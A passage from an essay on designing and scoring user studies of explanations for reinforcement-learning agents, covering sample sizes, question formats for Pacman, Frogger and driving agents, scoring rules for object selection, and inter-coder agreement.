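That many games gives only a 50% chance of a clear result. If the true gap is 12 steps, half of all such measurements will come out below 12, and their intervals will include zero. An 80% chance requires about 4,360 games, found by replacing 1.96 with 2.8 in the formula.

The ranking by score is more secure. The blue-ghost agent leads the power pill agent by 548 points. With an assumed standard deviation of 800, the margin of error on that difference after 50 games is 314 points, so the order holds. It would become uncertain at a standard deviation of about 1,400, which is plausible in a game where four blue ghosts in a row add 3,000 points. The 2020 ranking may rest on even fewer games. If those agents survived for around 700 steps per game, as two of their successors did, 10,000 steps amount to about 14 games. Simulated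 games are easier to get than participants, so there is little excuse for leaving the order uncertain.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn against using the standard error to measure spread, because it shrinks towards zero as the number of measurements grows, however variable the results are. The standard deviation can also mislead when results don't follow a bell curve. They trained agents 100 times on each of 59 control tasks with two algorithms, and only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with a bell curve. In one task, 30% of the training runs failed, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failures. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would suit game scores too.

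Their results concern variation between training runs, whereas the calculation above concerns games played by one finished agent. If participants only have to say which of two particular agents scores more, having those two play many games is enough. To claim that one reward function produces better players than another, researchers need to train several agents on each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found that conclusions based on averages from a few training runs can differ substantially from those of a fuller statistical analysis, and it urges researchers to report intervals.

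### How far apart the agents should be

A reliable gap between two agents can still be too small for people to see. Under the same assumptions, and with bell-shaped scores, the power pill agent would outscore the blue-ghost agent in 31% of pairs of games. In the survival comparison, the agent with the lower average would last longer in 48% of pairs. Someone who watched one full game of each agent and chose the one that survived longer would therefore pick the agent with the higher average only about 52% of the time.

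If a comparison is this hard, everyone scores near 50% and a good explanation can't show its worth, which is known as a floor effect. In a ceiling effect, the comparison is so easy that people get it right without an explanation. Amir and Amir's agents illustrate the value of a harder pair. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on plain HIGHLIGHTS mainly for the two agents closest in performance. (The later summary by Huber and colleagues identifies this pair as medium and high quality in the text and as low and medium in a caption.)

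How easily people can tell agents apart depends only partly on their scores. The two Space Invaders agents had nearly equal scores, but an agent confined to half the screen would have been easy to spot whatever its score. Before the explanations, 57% and 63% of participants identified the flawed agent, so the rate could still rise or fall.

An agent can also behave so monotonously that the choice of clips hardly matters. Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 kinds of summary and found that the kind had much less effect on how people rated the water-avoiding Frogger agent's ability to reach advanced levels (effect size 0.07) than on their ratings of the other two agents (0.32 and 0.39). Their measure of accuracy also left little room for better summaries to improve this agent's scores. It compared the distribution of people's ratings with the distribution of the agent's results, from 0 (identical)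 to 1 (completely different). This agent reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its results had no spread, and any varied set of ratings would score near 1. The distances were 0.98 or 0.99 for every kind of summary.

A pilot study without explanations will show whether a pair is too easy or too hard. Researchers who use several pairs should check each one separately, because an average can hide problems with the individual pairs. Suppose there are two pairs, and everyone gets one right and guesses on the other, with or without an explanation. Neither pair can then show a benefit from the explanation, even though the 75% average suggests a suitable level of difficulty.

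## Wording the retrospection question: objects, priorities and moments

Once researchers have an answer key, they still have to decide how participants will answer. Participants can tick objects on a list, describe the agent's strategy in their own words, rank what the agent values, or say what it does in particular situations. The choice matters because an explanation can seem useful with one of these questions but not with another.

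### Ticking objects

Object selection is quick, and participants who write badly can still do well at it. But a tick shows only that an object matters, not how. Someone who thinks the agent hunts ghosts and someone who thinks it runs away from them will both tick "ghosts". Two lists, one for things the agent tries to reach and one for things it tries to avoid, would distinguish these two participants.

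A tick also doesn't distinguish means from ends. Human players often eat a power pill to eat ghosts, whereas the power pill agents in these studies got little or no reward for ghosts. A participant who ticks "power pills" may have understood such an agent, or she may be thinking of the usual human plan. She also can't tick anything the researchers left off the list.

### Describing the strategy in free text

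An open question lets people mention things the researchers would not have listed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people at Oregon State University an open question. None of them studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged.

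Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. Each time they predicted which object it would attack, and then saw what it did. One group saw only that. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward-decomposition bars, and a fourth saw both. The bars rest on a way of splitting up the agent's value estimates. The agent learns a separate estimate for each type of reward c, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and adds them up to choose an action:

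Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each bar shows one of these estimates, such as a large gain from destroying a fort or a small loss from harm to a friend.

After the last decision, participants responded to the prompt "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method". The researchers looked mainly for four ideas in the answers: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. In the journal version of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) describe these as what the designers wanted the agent to do. The scoring key therefore needs the same checks against the agent's behaviour as a key based on rewards.

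People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points on a scale where the four ideas together earned 100. Reward bars also made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave the marginal result mentioned earlier (p = 0.086). The last two comparisons include people who saw both explanations, so neither shows the effect of the bars or the maps alone.

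The descriptions also show what people noticed. Anderson and colleagues single out four ideas:

| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | How many of them had seen the explanation in question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It considers future score | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It expects penalties when it shouldn't | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
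| It changes its behaviour when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

Half of all participants saw reward bars and about half saw saliency maps. If the explanations made no difference, at least 9 of 13 would come from the reward-bar groups about 13% of the time, and at least 10 of 15 from the saliency groups about 15% of the time, so those two rows are weak evidence. The other two rows are much stronger evidence, although the researchers picked these four ideas out of 18 because they showed interesting differences.

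The unwarranted penalties are an example of something a list of objects can't capture, because a tick next to "friendly forts" would not have shown that a participant had noticed them. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and attacked its friends, and its value estimates came to include the resulting losses. It stopped acting at random after training, but the estimates stayed the same. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia" and regard it as a kind of bug.

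When people leave a point out of a free-text answer, it is hard to tell whether they missed it. Only 46 of 124 people wrote that the agent maximises its score. The others could see the score on the screen, and some may have thought the point too obvious to mention. To check, researchers can follow the open question with a closed one on the same point.

Descriptions may also reflect what people knew beforehand. Among participants who saw no explanation, experience with strategy games correlated with better descriptions (r = 0.44) but hardly at all with better predictions (r = 0.09). But only about five people in that group lacked such experience, so the first correlation could easily change with a few more participants.

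Free-text answers can also help researchers write a closed questionnaire, because answer options drawn from participants' own words are less likely to omit what people think. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of what people infer when they watch agents learn, began with an exploratory experiment that produced four themes. This was followed by a larger questionnaire study meant to confirm and refine them.

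### Ranking what the agent values

In a ranking question, participants judge which of two things the agent prioritises. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used such questions for agents in Ms. Pacman and a driving simulation. For each pair of rewards, such as normal pills and power pills, participants chose the one the agent "cares about more" or answered that it "cares about both the same". Their score was the share of pairs they got right.

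The researchers analysed data from 159 participants for Pacman and 127 for driving. Some saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries and others saw random moments, with or without reward bars. The bars improved scores significantly in both environments. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random ones in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not in the driving simulation. With bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

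The bars nearly give away the answer, because participants have to say which reward the agent values more and the bars show how much of each reward it expects. One participant explained that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. People were evidently able to read the bars, whereas many struggled to read saliency maps, but someone can pick out the tallest bar without knowing what the agent will do next.

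The words "cares about more" are also ambiguous. One Pacman agent received a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, yet the answer key lists normal pills as its preference. The maze contains so many of them that they dominated its behaviour. Suppose the agent can be expected to eat 60 normal pills and two power pills in the near future. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, its expected reward is 60 points from normal pills and 10 from power pills, although each power pill earns five times as much as a normal pill. A participant who compares one pill of each kind will give the opposite answer to one who compares all the pills together. Septon and colleagues sensibly based the key on the agents' value estimates and actions over several full games, but participants also needed to know which meaning to use.

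Some pairs were hard because the agent valued both things almost equally. The table shows how many people got two such pairs right:

| What participants saw | Driving: speed over lane changes | Pacman: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time, and no group did better than that on the Pacman pair. The people who saw plain random moments did clearly worse (95% confidence interval 0% to 23%). They mostly leaned towards a wrong answer rather than guessing, perhaps because Pacman eats normal pills wherever he goes. Septon and colleagues take the results on these pairs as a sign that HIGHLIGHTS and bars together help with close comparisons. The evidence is weak, because the intervals for the two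 groups with bars overlap in the driving simulation, and in Pacman adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS raised the share of correct answers by one percentage point.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, asked similar questions about three driving agents, which received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. Their new explanation shows the path the car took alongside a red rectangle marking where it would have gone over the next seven steps if the agent had taken its second-best action. In the first study, the researchers recruited 147 people, analysed data from 115 and showed each participant one type of explanation. In the second, they recruited 50, analysed data from 49 and showed each participant three types.

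| Explanation | Correct pairs, first study | Correct pairs, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| Counterfactual outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination scored higher than either explanation alone (p < 0.001). In the second study the combination always came last in the order, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem and produced almost the same score. Participants didn't enjoy the combination, however, and 26 of the 49 ranked it last.

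Whether 42% and 45% are good scores depends on how many answer options each question had. Both are above chance with three options (33%) but below it with two (50%). Amitai and colleagues describe the scores as better than random, which is true only if there were at least three options, yet they use a coin toss as the baseline when they discuss a further experiment. Researchers should report the answer options along with the scores.

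The article also contradicts itself about what one agent preferred. Its reward table gives Agent 1 8 points for the right-most lane and 3 for changing lanes, but the text calls lane changes the agent's first preference and the right-most lane its second. The right answer for that pair depends on whether the table or the text is correct. As the text points out, a car has to change lanes to reach the right-most one, so a viewer who sees it move over can't easily tell whether the agent values changing lanes or being in the right-most lane.

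Answers to pairwise questions can contradict each other, which gives researchers a check on careless answering that doesn't depend on the answer key. If someone says that an agent prefers speed over lane changes, lane changes over the right lane, and the right lane over speed, at least one answer must be wrong. With three pairs and three options each, 14 of the 27 possible combinations are inconsistent, so a person who clicks at random will contradict herself 52% of the time.

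### Asking about situations and moments

A ranking doesn't show that an agent's priorities can change with the situation. For example, an agent may value a power pill far more when a ghost is close behind. To test whether people understand such differences, researchers have to ask about particular places or times.

Sequeira and Gervasio asked where the three Frogger agents spent their time and where they needed practice. Participants could choose the river, the road, the strip of grass between them and the strip at the bottom. The researchers recruited 82 people and kept 77 for the analysis. Each person saw the agents side by side, in six of the eleven kinds of summary. The researchers called the agents "players" so that participants would believe humans were playing.

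The best kind of summary depended on the question. The researchers measured how far the answers diverged from the agents' records, again from 0 for a perfect match to 1. For the question about time spent, summaries that mixed clips where the agent was certain what to do with clips where it was uncertain were the most dependable, with a divergence of at most 0.18 for any agent. For the question about practice, the same mixture gave a divergence of 0.35 for the best player, while a mixture of frequent and infrequent situations gave 0.01.

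Because this measure compares the whole group's answers with the agent's record, a group can score well even if every member is wrong. Suppose an agent spends half its time on the road and half on the river. If half the participants tick only the road and the other half tick only the river, the group's answers match the record perfectly, even though nobody has noticed that the agent divides its time.

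People also have to go beyond the clips to answer the question about time. A summary made up of rare situations doesn't show where a player normally spends its time, so a participant could remember every clip correctly and still give the wrong answer. For the far-sighted agent, such summaries produced a divergence of 0.77.

Questions about a single moment are easier to mark. When participants in Anderson and colleagues' study predicted an attack, the right answer was what the agent did next. More than three-quarters of them got the fourth decision wrong. Many expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friend, but it attacked a different enemy. None of the agent's six reward types was for damaging tanks, which may be why it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. Someone could correctly write that the agent attacks enemies rather than friends and still get this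 prediction wrong.

The reverse also happened at the sixth decision, when one participant correctly predicted the target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". According to the answer key for the descriptions, the agent generally prefers healthy targets. The participant may have been right for the wrong reason, or the general rule may not hold at that moment. To find out which, the researchers would have to change the objects' health and run the agent again.

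Researchers can also ask what people would do at a given moment. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a study by Huang and colleagues in which people watched two agents play Pong and said when they would take over. This question tests whether people know when an agent needs help, and researchers could score the answers by checking whether the agent goes on to fail.

Another possibility is to ask people to pick the moment when the agent's choice mattered most. One potential key is the gap between action values that HIGHLIGHTS uses. Amitai and colleagues tried this kind of gap for selecting scenes and dropped it, because the car tended to return to its original path after one different action and the two outcomes looked almost the same. They instead let both versions run for k steps and compared the agent's value estimates for the states it reached:

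Importance = |V(state after the chosen action and k steps) − V(state after the alternative and k steps)|

This is a better basis for a question about critical moments because it accounts for the consequences of the choice. It still relies on the agent's own estimates, V, which may be wrong. Researchers could avoid that by playing both versions to the end many times and comparing the actual scores.

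Asking which past experience shaped a decision would be harder. To be sure of the answer, researchers would have to retrain the agent without that experience and see whether the decision changed. Even then, if two similar experiences had each been enough to produce the decision, removing only one would not change it.

### Separating recall from interpretation

A participant may answer wrongly because she has forgotten the clips or because she has misinterpreted them. Researchers need to tell these causes apart to know whether an explanation is clear.

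The simplest way to reduce reliance on memory is to let people watch again. Sequeira and Gervasio's participants could replay and rewind the videos as often as they liked, and Amitai and colleagues' participants could return to the explanations while answering. Septon and colleagues gave participants buttons that jumped to each scene. Anderson and colleagues' open question relied more on memory because it came at the end of a two-hour session, when participants could have seen the first decisions more than an hour earlier.

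If participants can't rewatch the clips, differences in memory can look like differences in understanding. Suppose two explanations are equally clear, so 70% of the people who remember the clips interpret them correctly with either one. If 90% remember the clips from one explanation and 60% from the other, and everyone who forgets answers wrongly, the scores will be 63% and 42%. If everyone could rewatch the clips, both scores would be 70%. Forgetting can also hide part of a real difference. If 80% interpret one explanation correctly and 60% the other, but only half of each group remember the clips, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10.

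Closed-video tests could separate their questions the way research on pilots does. Experimenters freeze a flight simulator without warning, blank the displays and ask what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. In a study of agents, "In how many of the five clips did Pacman eat a blue ghost?" would test recall, because the clips alone determine the answer, while "Does this agent go out of its way to eat blue ghosts?" would test interpretation. If someone gets only the recall question right, forgetting probably doesn't explain their mistake on the other.

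The right version depends on how people will use the explanation. An engineer inspecting an agent can replay a recording, so an open video suits her. A driver who saw a demonstration of a self-driving car last week has to rely on memory. Researchers who leave the video open should still record how often people replay it, because some will answer from memory.

Instructions can influence interpretation too. Septon and colleagues showed participants an example clip in which Pacman goes straight to a power pill and then returns, and told them that this suggested an interest in power pills. One participant later justified an answer by writing that "the pacman would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around". The researchers cite this as a sign that HIGHLIGHTS showed useful information, but the participant could also have been looking for the pattern in the example. An example from a different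 game would teach people how to use the videos without giving them a ready-made interpretation.

### One agent, four questions

Septon and colleagues' power pill agent shows how much the format matters. According to the answer key, it values power pills most, and normal pills and blue ghosts equally. Here is how researchers could ask what it is after in each format:

| Format | Question | Right answer |
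|---|---|---|
| Free text | What is this agent trying to do? Is there anything it passes up? | It goes for power pills and has no special interest in blue ghosts |
| Moment | Pacman has just eaten a power pill. A blue ghost is close by on the left and another power pill is further away on the right. Which way will he go? | Whatever the agent does when researchers run it from this position; its priorities suggest right |
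| Ranking | Which does the agent value more overall: power pills or normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts, normal pills or blue ghosts? Or does it value both the same? | Power pills; power pills; both the same |
| Objects | Which of these six objects does the agent try hardest to reach? Tick up to three. | Power pills |

A participant might wrongly believe that the agent eats power pills to hunt ghosts. She would tick power pills and blue ghosts, so her object selection would be partly right. She would rank blue ghosts first and get only one pair in the ranking right. She would expect Pacman to turn left, and in free text she would state the mistaken plan explicitly.

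Another participant has noticed only that Pacman eats a lot of power pills. He ticks the right object and nothing else, as someone who understood the agent would. The choice between left and right is more revealing, because he has to decide whether the agent would give up an easy ghost for a distant pill. The last pair in the ranking is also more revealing, because what he noticed doesn't help him order it.

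Researchers who use several formats should start with free text, because the other three questions mention power pills. Septon and colleagues asked for a description first, but they had already told participants in the instructions that one agent might care more about normal pills and another more about power pills.

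## Scoring answers about what mattered

The participant who thinks the power pill agent hunts ghosts ticks one right object and one wrong one. Researchers could reasonably give her half marks, no marks, or something in between. Their choice can determine which explanation seems to work better, and whether participants need to tell the agents apart to score well.

### The points in the 2020 study

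Huber and colleagues scored each object separately for each agent. Participants earned 1 point for ticking an object that was connected to the agent's specific goal or was the agent's source of information, which for all three agents was Pacman's position. They lost half a point for an object that brought the agent reward but wasn't its focus, and a full point for one unrelated to the reward. Anyone who ticked more than three objects scored zero.

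| Object | Power pill agent | Regular agent | Fear-ghosts agent | Ticked for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Normal pills | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Power pills | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ghosts | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue ghosts | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cherries | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

The last column is the total of each row, which is the number of points a participant collects by ticking that object every time. This column isn't in the article.

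The best possible answers are Pacman and power pills for the power pill agent (2 points), Pacman and blue ghosts for the regular agent (2 points), and Pacman, ghosts and blue ghosts for the fear-ghosts agent (3 points). The maximum total is 7, and the minimum is −6, for ticking three of the items that lose the most points for each agent.

Participants could tick "up to" three objects, but only one agent had three right answers. Someone who thought they had to tick three could score at most 5.5. Ticking more than three objects scored zero, but ticking three wrong objects for the power pill agent scored −3. A participant who did the latter would have scored higher by ticking all six.

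### Random and constant answers

The article gives no baseline scores, but they follow from the table. Suppose that someone ticks three objects at random for each agent. The expected score for an agent is three times the average of its column:

- Power pill agent: 3 × (−2/6) = −1
- Regular agent: 3 × (0/6) = 0
- Fear-ghosts agent: 3 × (1.5/6) = 0.75

The chance score is the sum, −0.25. All four groups did better than that, even the one with the lowest mean (0.73).

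Constant answers are a harder baseline to beat. A participant who ticks only Pacman every time scores 3.0, which is higher than the mean of any group in the study (the best was 2.55). Ticking Pacman and blue ghosts every time scores 4.0, the most any constant answer can score. Adding power pills doesn't change the score.

This doesn't mean that the participants understood less than someone who always ticks the same box. They had no way of knowing that Pacman counted as a right answer, and many probably took the question to be about what the agent was after. The problem is that the total mixes two things, telling the agents apart and knowing an object that is right for all of them. Compare two participants:

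- One ticks Pacman and blue ghosts for every agent.
- The other ticks power pills for the power pill agent, blue ghosts for the regular agent, and ghosts and blue ghosts for the fear-ghosts agent.

Both participants score 4. The first may not have noticed any difference between the agents, while the second identified each agent's goal and left out only Pacman.

The same mixture makes a gain harder to interpret. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without saliency maps raised the mean by one point. A group would also gain exactly one point if everyone started ticking blue ghosts for all three agents, perhaps because the clips showed a lot of them. Huber and colleagues charted how often people ticked Pacman and how often they ticked the agents' goals, which separates those two sources of points. But blue ghosts were a goal of two of the three agents, so a person could also earn points for goals by giving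 the same answer for every agent.

As a simple correction, researchers calculate a participant's average total over all the ways of assigning her three answers to the three agents, and subtract it from her actual total. A participant who gives the same answer for every agent always scores zero, because reassigning her answers doesn't change her total.

For the participant who left out Pacman, the values in the last column of the table are 0 for power pills, 1 for blue ghosts, and 0.5 for ghosts and blue ghosts together. Their average is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, so her corrected score is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Someone who gave the right three answers in a random order would get half of the perfect score on average, so a participant with a perfect 7 has a corrected score of 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. The two corrected scores are equal because ticking Pacman never helps to tell the agents apart.

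Researchers should report this figure alongside the total. Ticking cherries loses a participant a full point for one agent and half a point for the other two, so she can raise her corrected score slightly by ticking cherries for those two.

### The stricter rule of 2023

Huber and colleagues used a different rule in 2023. Participants could tick up to two objects and earned one point if they ticked the agent's key object and no other, except that ticking Pacman did not affect the score. The three agents' key objects were power pills, blue ghosts and ghosts, respectively, so the maximum score was 3.

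A participant who ticks only blue ghosts for every agent scores 1. No constant answer can score more, because no object is the key for more than one agent. The control group, which saw the agents' states and actions without counterfactuals, averaged 0.8, which is below that constant answer but better than chance. Two random ticks per agent would average a total of 0.2 across the three agents, because only one of the 15 possible pairs of objects is right for any given agent. One random tick per agent would average 0.5.

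This rule is useful because a score of 1 has a clear meaning. Participants whose answers don't depend on which agent they are watching can't average more than 1, however they choose their ticks. If a group's mean is reliably higher, its members must have told the agents apart to some extent. The two groups with counterfactuals averaged 1.18 and 1.65. Under the 2020 rule, a group would have needed a mean above 4 to show the same thing, and none came close.

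The rule's drawback is that it gives no credit for partial knowledge. For the power pill agent, someone who ticks power pills and normal pills scores zero, the same as someone who ticks cherries.

The free tick for Pacman creates a less obvious problem. A participant who uses both ticks can score only if one of them is Pacman. Imagine two groups in which everybody knows the key object and uses both ticks. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other choose Pacman as their second object, the groups will average 0.6 and 0.3 points per agent, even though they know the agents' goals equally well. Huber and colleagues found that the groups differed in how often they ticked Pacman much as they differed in their scores. People who understood the agents better may also have understood that Pacman's position mattered, but some of the difference in scores could come from how people used their second tick.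 Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing one tick for the agent's main goal and asking about its sources of information separately.

### All-or-nothing, partial credit and penalties

Examiners have argued for decades about how to score questions with several right answers. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) collected 41 scoring rules and applied them to the same exam answers from dental students. When students marked each statement as true or false without knowing how many were true, the mean score for 828 answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.96 out of 1, depending on the rule. When students knew how many options to select, the mean for 1,931 answers ranged from 0.50 to 0.98.

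Object selection falls between these formats, because participants know the maximum number of objects they can tick but not how many are correct. Researchers have no standard scoring rule to borrow. *Relation between examinees' true knowledge and examination scores* (Raupach, Wiegand and Kanzow, 2021) found no consensus on the best rule for true-or-false sets.

The differences are easiest to see on a few invented answers. Take the power pill agent of 2020, for which Pacman and power pills are right and the other four objects are wrong. Here are five ways of scoring, all with a maximum of 1:

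- **All-or-nothing** gives 1 for exactly the right set of ticks and 0 for anything else.
- **Right ticks only** gives half a point for each of the two right objects and ignores wrong ticks.
- **Every box** gives a sixth of a point for each box that the participant treated correctly, whether by ticking it or by leaving it empty.
- **Right minus wrong** adds half a point for each right tick and takes away half a point for each wrong one, but never goes below zero.
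- **Hits minus false alarms** takes the share of right objects that the participant ticked and subtracts the share of wrong objects that she ticked.

| Objects ticked | All-or-nothing | Right ticks only | Every box | Right minus wrong | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, power pills | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power pills | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power pills, blue ghosts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.25 |
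| Pacman, power pills, blue ghosts | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

All-or-nothing scoring treats someone who missed one object the same as someone who ticked nothing. If only correct ticks count, the best strategy is to tick everything. Scoring every box, with credit for those correctly left empty, gives 0.67 to a participant who ticks nothing, because most of the boxes should be empty. In the dental exam, the mean score on the true-or-false sets was 0.51 with all-or-nothing scoring and 0.86 with every box scored.

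The rules also differ in how they rank imperfect answers. Suppose one answer leaves out Pacman and another includes him but wrongly adds blue ghosts. Right minus wrong gives the two answers the same score, whereas hits minus false alarms gives the second a higher score. If one explanation tends to produce the first kind of answer and another the second, the choice of scoring rule will determine the result.

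The American nursing licence exam, the NCLEX, uses several of these ideas. NCSBN's *Next Generation NCLEX News* (2021) describes three scoring models, with all-or-nothing scoring for questions that have a single answer. A presentation from AACN, an association of nursing colleges, explains the penalty version. Candidates gain a point for each right answer and lose one for each wrong one, and a total below zero counts as zero. In the presentation's example, three of the five football players listed played for the Chicago Bears. Someone who ticks all five gets one point, instead of the three they would get without the penalty.

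Many examiners dislike penalties, but two objections to them have little force in a user study. Kanzow and colleagues advise against rules that produce negative scores, for legal reasons, but participants' degrees don't depend on their answers about Pacman. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* objects that penalties discourage people from answering, but a penalty can't discourage participants who don't know about it. Researchers still need to set its size carefully, because a penalty can reward people for ticking few boxes or for ticking many.

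### Separating knowledge from eagerness to tick

Some participants tick every object that might matter, while others tick only those they are sure of. Psychologists have long seen the same difference in detection tasks, such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. An observer who readily reports blips catches more real ones but also raises more false alarms, so psychologists record both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In object selection, the hit rate is the share of the right objects that a participant ticks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the wrong objects that they tick.

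Someone who ticks boxes at random will, on average, tick right and wrong objects at the same rate, so the expected difference between the two rates is zero however many boxes she ticks. Kanzow and colleagues' collection includes a rule with the same weights, in which each right tick adds 1/t and each wrong tick subtracts 1/(n − t), where n is the number of options and t is the number of right ones.

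By this standard, the 2020 penalties were the wrong way round. The power pill agent had two right objects and four wrong ones, so random ticks would average zero if each wrong tick lost half a point. The actual penalty was a full point, which favoured participants who ticked few objects. The fear-ghosts agent had three of each, so the penalty should have been a full point. It was only half a point, which favoured participants who ticked many.

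Suppose that an eager group ticks 70% of the right objects and 30% of the wrong ones, and that a cautious group ticks 50% and 10%. The difference is 40 percentage points in both groups. The 2020 rule gives these means:

| Agent | Eager group | Cautious group |
|---|---|---|
| Power pill | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fear-ghosts | 1.65 | 1.35 |

The cautious group would seem to have understood more if judged only on the power pill agent, and less if judged only on the fear-ghosts agent. If researchers report the two rates separately, readers can see that one group simply ticked more.

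Saliency maps could easily have such an effect if the green patches lead people to tick more of the objects near Pacman, both right and wrong ones. Each answer contains only six boxes, so the rates for one person and one agent are very rough. They become useful when researchers average them over a group.

### Scoring descriptions in the participants' own words

Someone has to decide what each participant meant before written answers can be scored. In the 2020 study, a coder read the strategy descriptions and found 67 different concepts. The researchers merged these into 16 groups, such as "avoid ghosts", "eat blue ghosts" and "random movement". For each agent, a group was positive if it fitted the agent's strategy, neutral if it correctly described a by-product, and negative if it went against the strategy. A description earned a point for every positive group it contained and lost a point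 for every negative one.

One participant wrote that the agent mainly avoided ghosts while it ate normal pills. The participant added that it could be seen eating a power pill but didn't go after the ghosts. The coder recorded three concepts: prioritising normal pills, avoiding ghosts and not caring about blue ghosts. The score depends on which agent the participant was describing:

| Group | Power pill agent | Regular agent | Fear-ghosts agent |
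|---|---|---|---|
| Eat normal pills | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid ghosts | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ignore blue ghosts | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | −2 | 0 |

This method can distinguish plans that look the same in object selection. For the power pill agent, the answer "Prioritising power pills to eat ghosts" belongs to two groups, eating power pills and eating blue ghosts, whose scores cancel out. "Prioritising power pills, but not eating ghosts" earns two points.

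But merging concepts loses information. The researchers put "eating normal pills" and "prioritising normal pills" in the same group. The power pill agent does eat normal pills, but it doesn't prioritise them. Both answers are scored as neutral, so a participant who gets the agent's main priority wrong in this way isn't penalised.

Constant answers are an even bigger problem here than in object selection. Saying that the agent focuses on the area around Pacman, or that it ignores cherries, scores positively for all three agents. A participant who wrote "it watches the area around Pacman and ignores cherries" three times would score 6, far above the best group's mean of 2.13.

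The apparent benefit of the maps seems to have come mainly from more mentions of the area around Pacman. The people who mentioned it may have learned something true about where the agents got their information, or they may have simply reported where the green patches were. Either way, the gain doesn't show that the maps helped them tell one agent's strategy from another's.

Longer answers also have more chances to gain or lose points. Researchers can check for this by comparing the number of groups mentioned in each condition, as they can with the number of ticks.

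### What a second coder would add

Using an outside coder reduced the risk of reading answers in favour of the hypothesis. But the coder worked alone, and the article reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. The description above, for example, mentions that the agent ate a power pill, but the coder didn't record that. Another coder might have, which would have raised the score for the power pill agent from 0 to 1. The difference between the groups with and without maps was only 0.63 points, summed over three descriptions.

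A second coder would apply the same list of concepts to the same answers, or to a random sample of them, without seeing the first coder's decisions. Neither should know which explanation a participant saw. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

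Suppose two coders check 100 descriptions for "avoid ghosts". They both find it in 20 and both find it missing in 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder finding it in ten where the other doesn't. They therefore agree on 80% of the descriptions. Each coder finds the concept in 30%, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

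The gap is wider for rare concepts. Suppose both coders find "staying in corners" in one of 100 descriptions, neither finds it in 94, one coder alone finds it in two, and the other alone finds it in three. They agree 95% of the time, but kappa is only 0.26, because two people who rarely record a concept will nearly always agree by chance that it is missing. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement for each of the 16 groups, especially those that produce the result. In this study, that would be "focus on Pacman".

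If coders find low agreement before the scoring starts, they can discuss the answers on which they differ, sharpen the definitions and code a fresh sample. If the coding stays unreliable, errors unrelated to the condition will usually make a real difference between groups harder to detect. This may partly explain the marginal result for the maps.

High agreement has limits too, because it only shows that coders read the descriptions the same way. Two coders can agree perfectly that a description of the regular agent contains "avoid ghosts", and the researchers can still be wrong to mark that as an error, since the regular agent also had something to lose when a ghost caught it. Only the checks on the answer key can establish whether what participants wrote was true.

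### Why percentages from different studies don't compare

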